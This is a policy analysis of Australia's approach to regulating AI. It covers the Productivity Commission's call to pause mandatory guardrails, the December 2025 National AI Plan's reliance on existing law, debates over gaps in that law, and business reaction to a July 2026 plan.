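Reporting every four years looks badly suited to AI. If the minister had published a first assessment in August 2025, the next would be due in August 2029. The government proposed the guardrails, abandoned them and outlined another plan for AI regulation in under two years. The charter would partly address this problem, because stewards would have to keep their rules current at all times, regulators would report every year, and the official in charge could bring the assessment forward. But nothing in the charter would force anyone to act sooner. A requirement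 to review the rules after a serious incident would help.

Cox's argument about categories applies equally to new AI rules and existing law. New products might soon outgrow a fixed legal category of high-risk AI, but older categories such as "medical device" and "publisher" predate chatbots and may fit them poorly. An opponent of AI-specific rules who uses the argument therefore cannot assume that the existing categories are adequate.

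### The call for a pause

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked the government to pause work on the guardrails until it had finished checking existing law for gaps. King and Abramson (2025) defended the commission's approach in *Regulating AI the right way*. They compared AI with computers and the internet, which have helped triple the average Australian's living standards since the 1960s. They put AI's benefits to Australia at $116 billion over the next decade and called the estimate relatively conservative.

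The $116 billion is a reason to care about AI, but it does not measure what the guardrails would have cost. The case for a pause depends on how much of that sum the guardrails would have prevented or delayed, and on how much harm they would have avoided. The loss would have been large if they had delayed a tenth of the benefits, but there might have been no loss at all if they had made people more willing to use AI.

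Stutchbury, of CIS, endorsed "the thrust" of *Creating a more dynamic and resilient economy*, in which the commission discussed regulation in general. The call for a pause came in a separate report on data and digital technology, so his endorsement does not show that CIS wanted one.

*Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), accepts that the commission was not simply against regulation, but criticises it for being clearer about the protections it disliked than about those it wanted. For example, the commission said that some privacy reform might help, but opposed a right to make companies delete personal information. An "existing law first" approach depends on the quality of that law, and UTS considers Australia's privacy protections outdated.

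### The National AI Plan

Instead of pausing work on the mandatory guardrails, the government dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied on existing laws. It had already done so when the Productivity Commission published its final report later that month. Voluntary guidance remained, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the government was willing to revise the plan as new risks appeared.

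Sinha (2025), in *Is Australia's light-touch approach to regulating AI innovative or insufficient?*, summed up the strategy as building first and regulating later. The plan promoted Australia as a place for data centres and AI investment, and left privacy, copyright and accountability to existing laws and future reviews.

By early March 2026 the government had also scrapped the advisory body of AI experts it had promised in 2024. The AI researcher Toby Walsh warned that without guardrails young people could be "sacrificed for the profits of big tech", as Bello y Villarino and Fraser report.

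No source credits CIS with any of these decisions. The reliance on existing law is closer to the approach of the Productivity Commission, whose commissioner Stephen King had argued since December 2023 for trying existing law first.

### Are the old laws enough?

Bello y Villarino and Fraser object that Australia will have to retrofit old laws to AI, which leaves people uncertain about what the law requires. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, a patient may not know whether to blame the developer or the clinic that installed it. A court may eventually decide, but only after someone has suffered harm and can afford to sue.

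The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* lists more specific gaps. People can barely audit some AI systems, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Autonomous decisions complicate liability. Cybersecurity law does not cover misinformation or bioengineering, and competition law is poorly suited to a handful of dominant AI firms. The article compares waiting to regulate AI with how governments treated social media, which they considered harmless until after it had caused damage.

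The hiring example shows that the auditing problem is real. The point about cybersecurity law is weaker, because other laws deal with dangerous biological material, and the question is whether those laws are adequate. Market concentration is a poor argument for the guardrails in particular, because they would not have broken up any dominant firm, and their fixed costs might have made it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

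Supporters of existing law can also reply that a new statute creates its own uncertainty. The 2024 proposal did not say how severe a harm had to be to make a use high-risk, so companies and courts would have had to work that out too. Existing laws at least have regulators and past cases to draw on.

This reply is persuasive only if the government looks for the gaps and fills them. The commission wanted to pause the guardrails during that work, but the government abandoned them and left hard questions to later reviews. Someone who agreed with the commission in August could reasonably have been disappointed by the government's decision in December.

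### The July 2026 plan

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese outlined a plan for AI regulation. Bran Black leads the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies. In *Over-regulation would strangle Australia's AI ambitions*, he welcomed the decision to put AI at the centre of the economic agenda but warned of "pitfalls". He argued that decisions over the following twelve months could shape the economy for decades, and that with the right policy settings AI would bring better health care and safer workplaces.

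His warning suggests that business did not think the December plan had settled the matter. The article presents regulation as a balance between easing people's anxieties and encouraging investment. That leaves out people with more concrete complaints, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty program.
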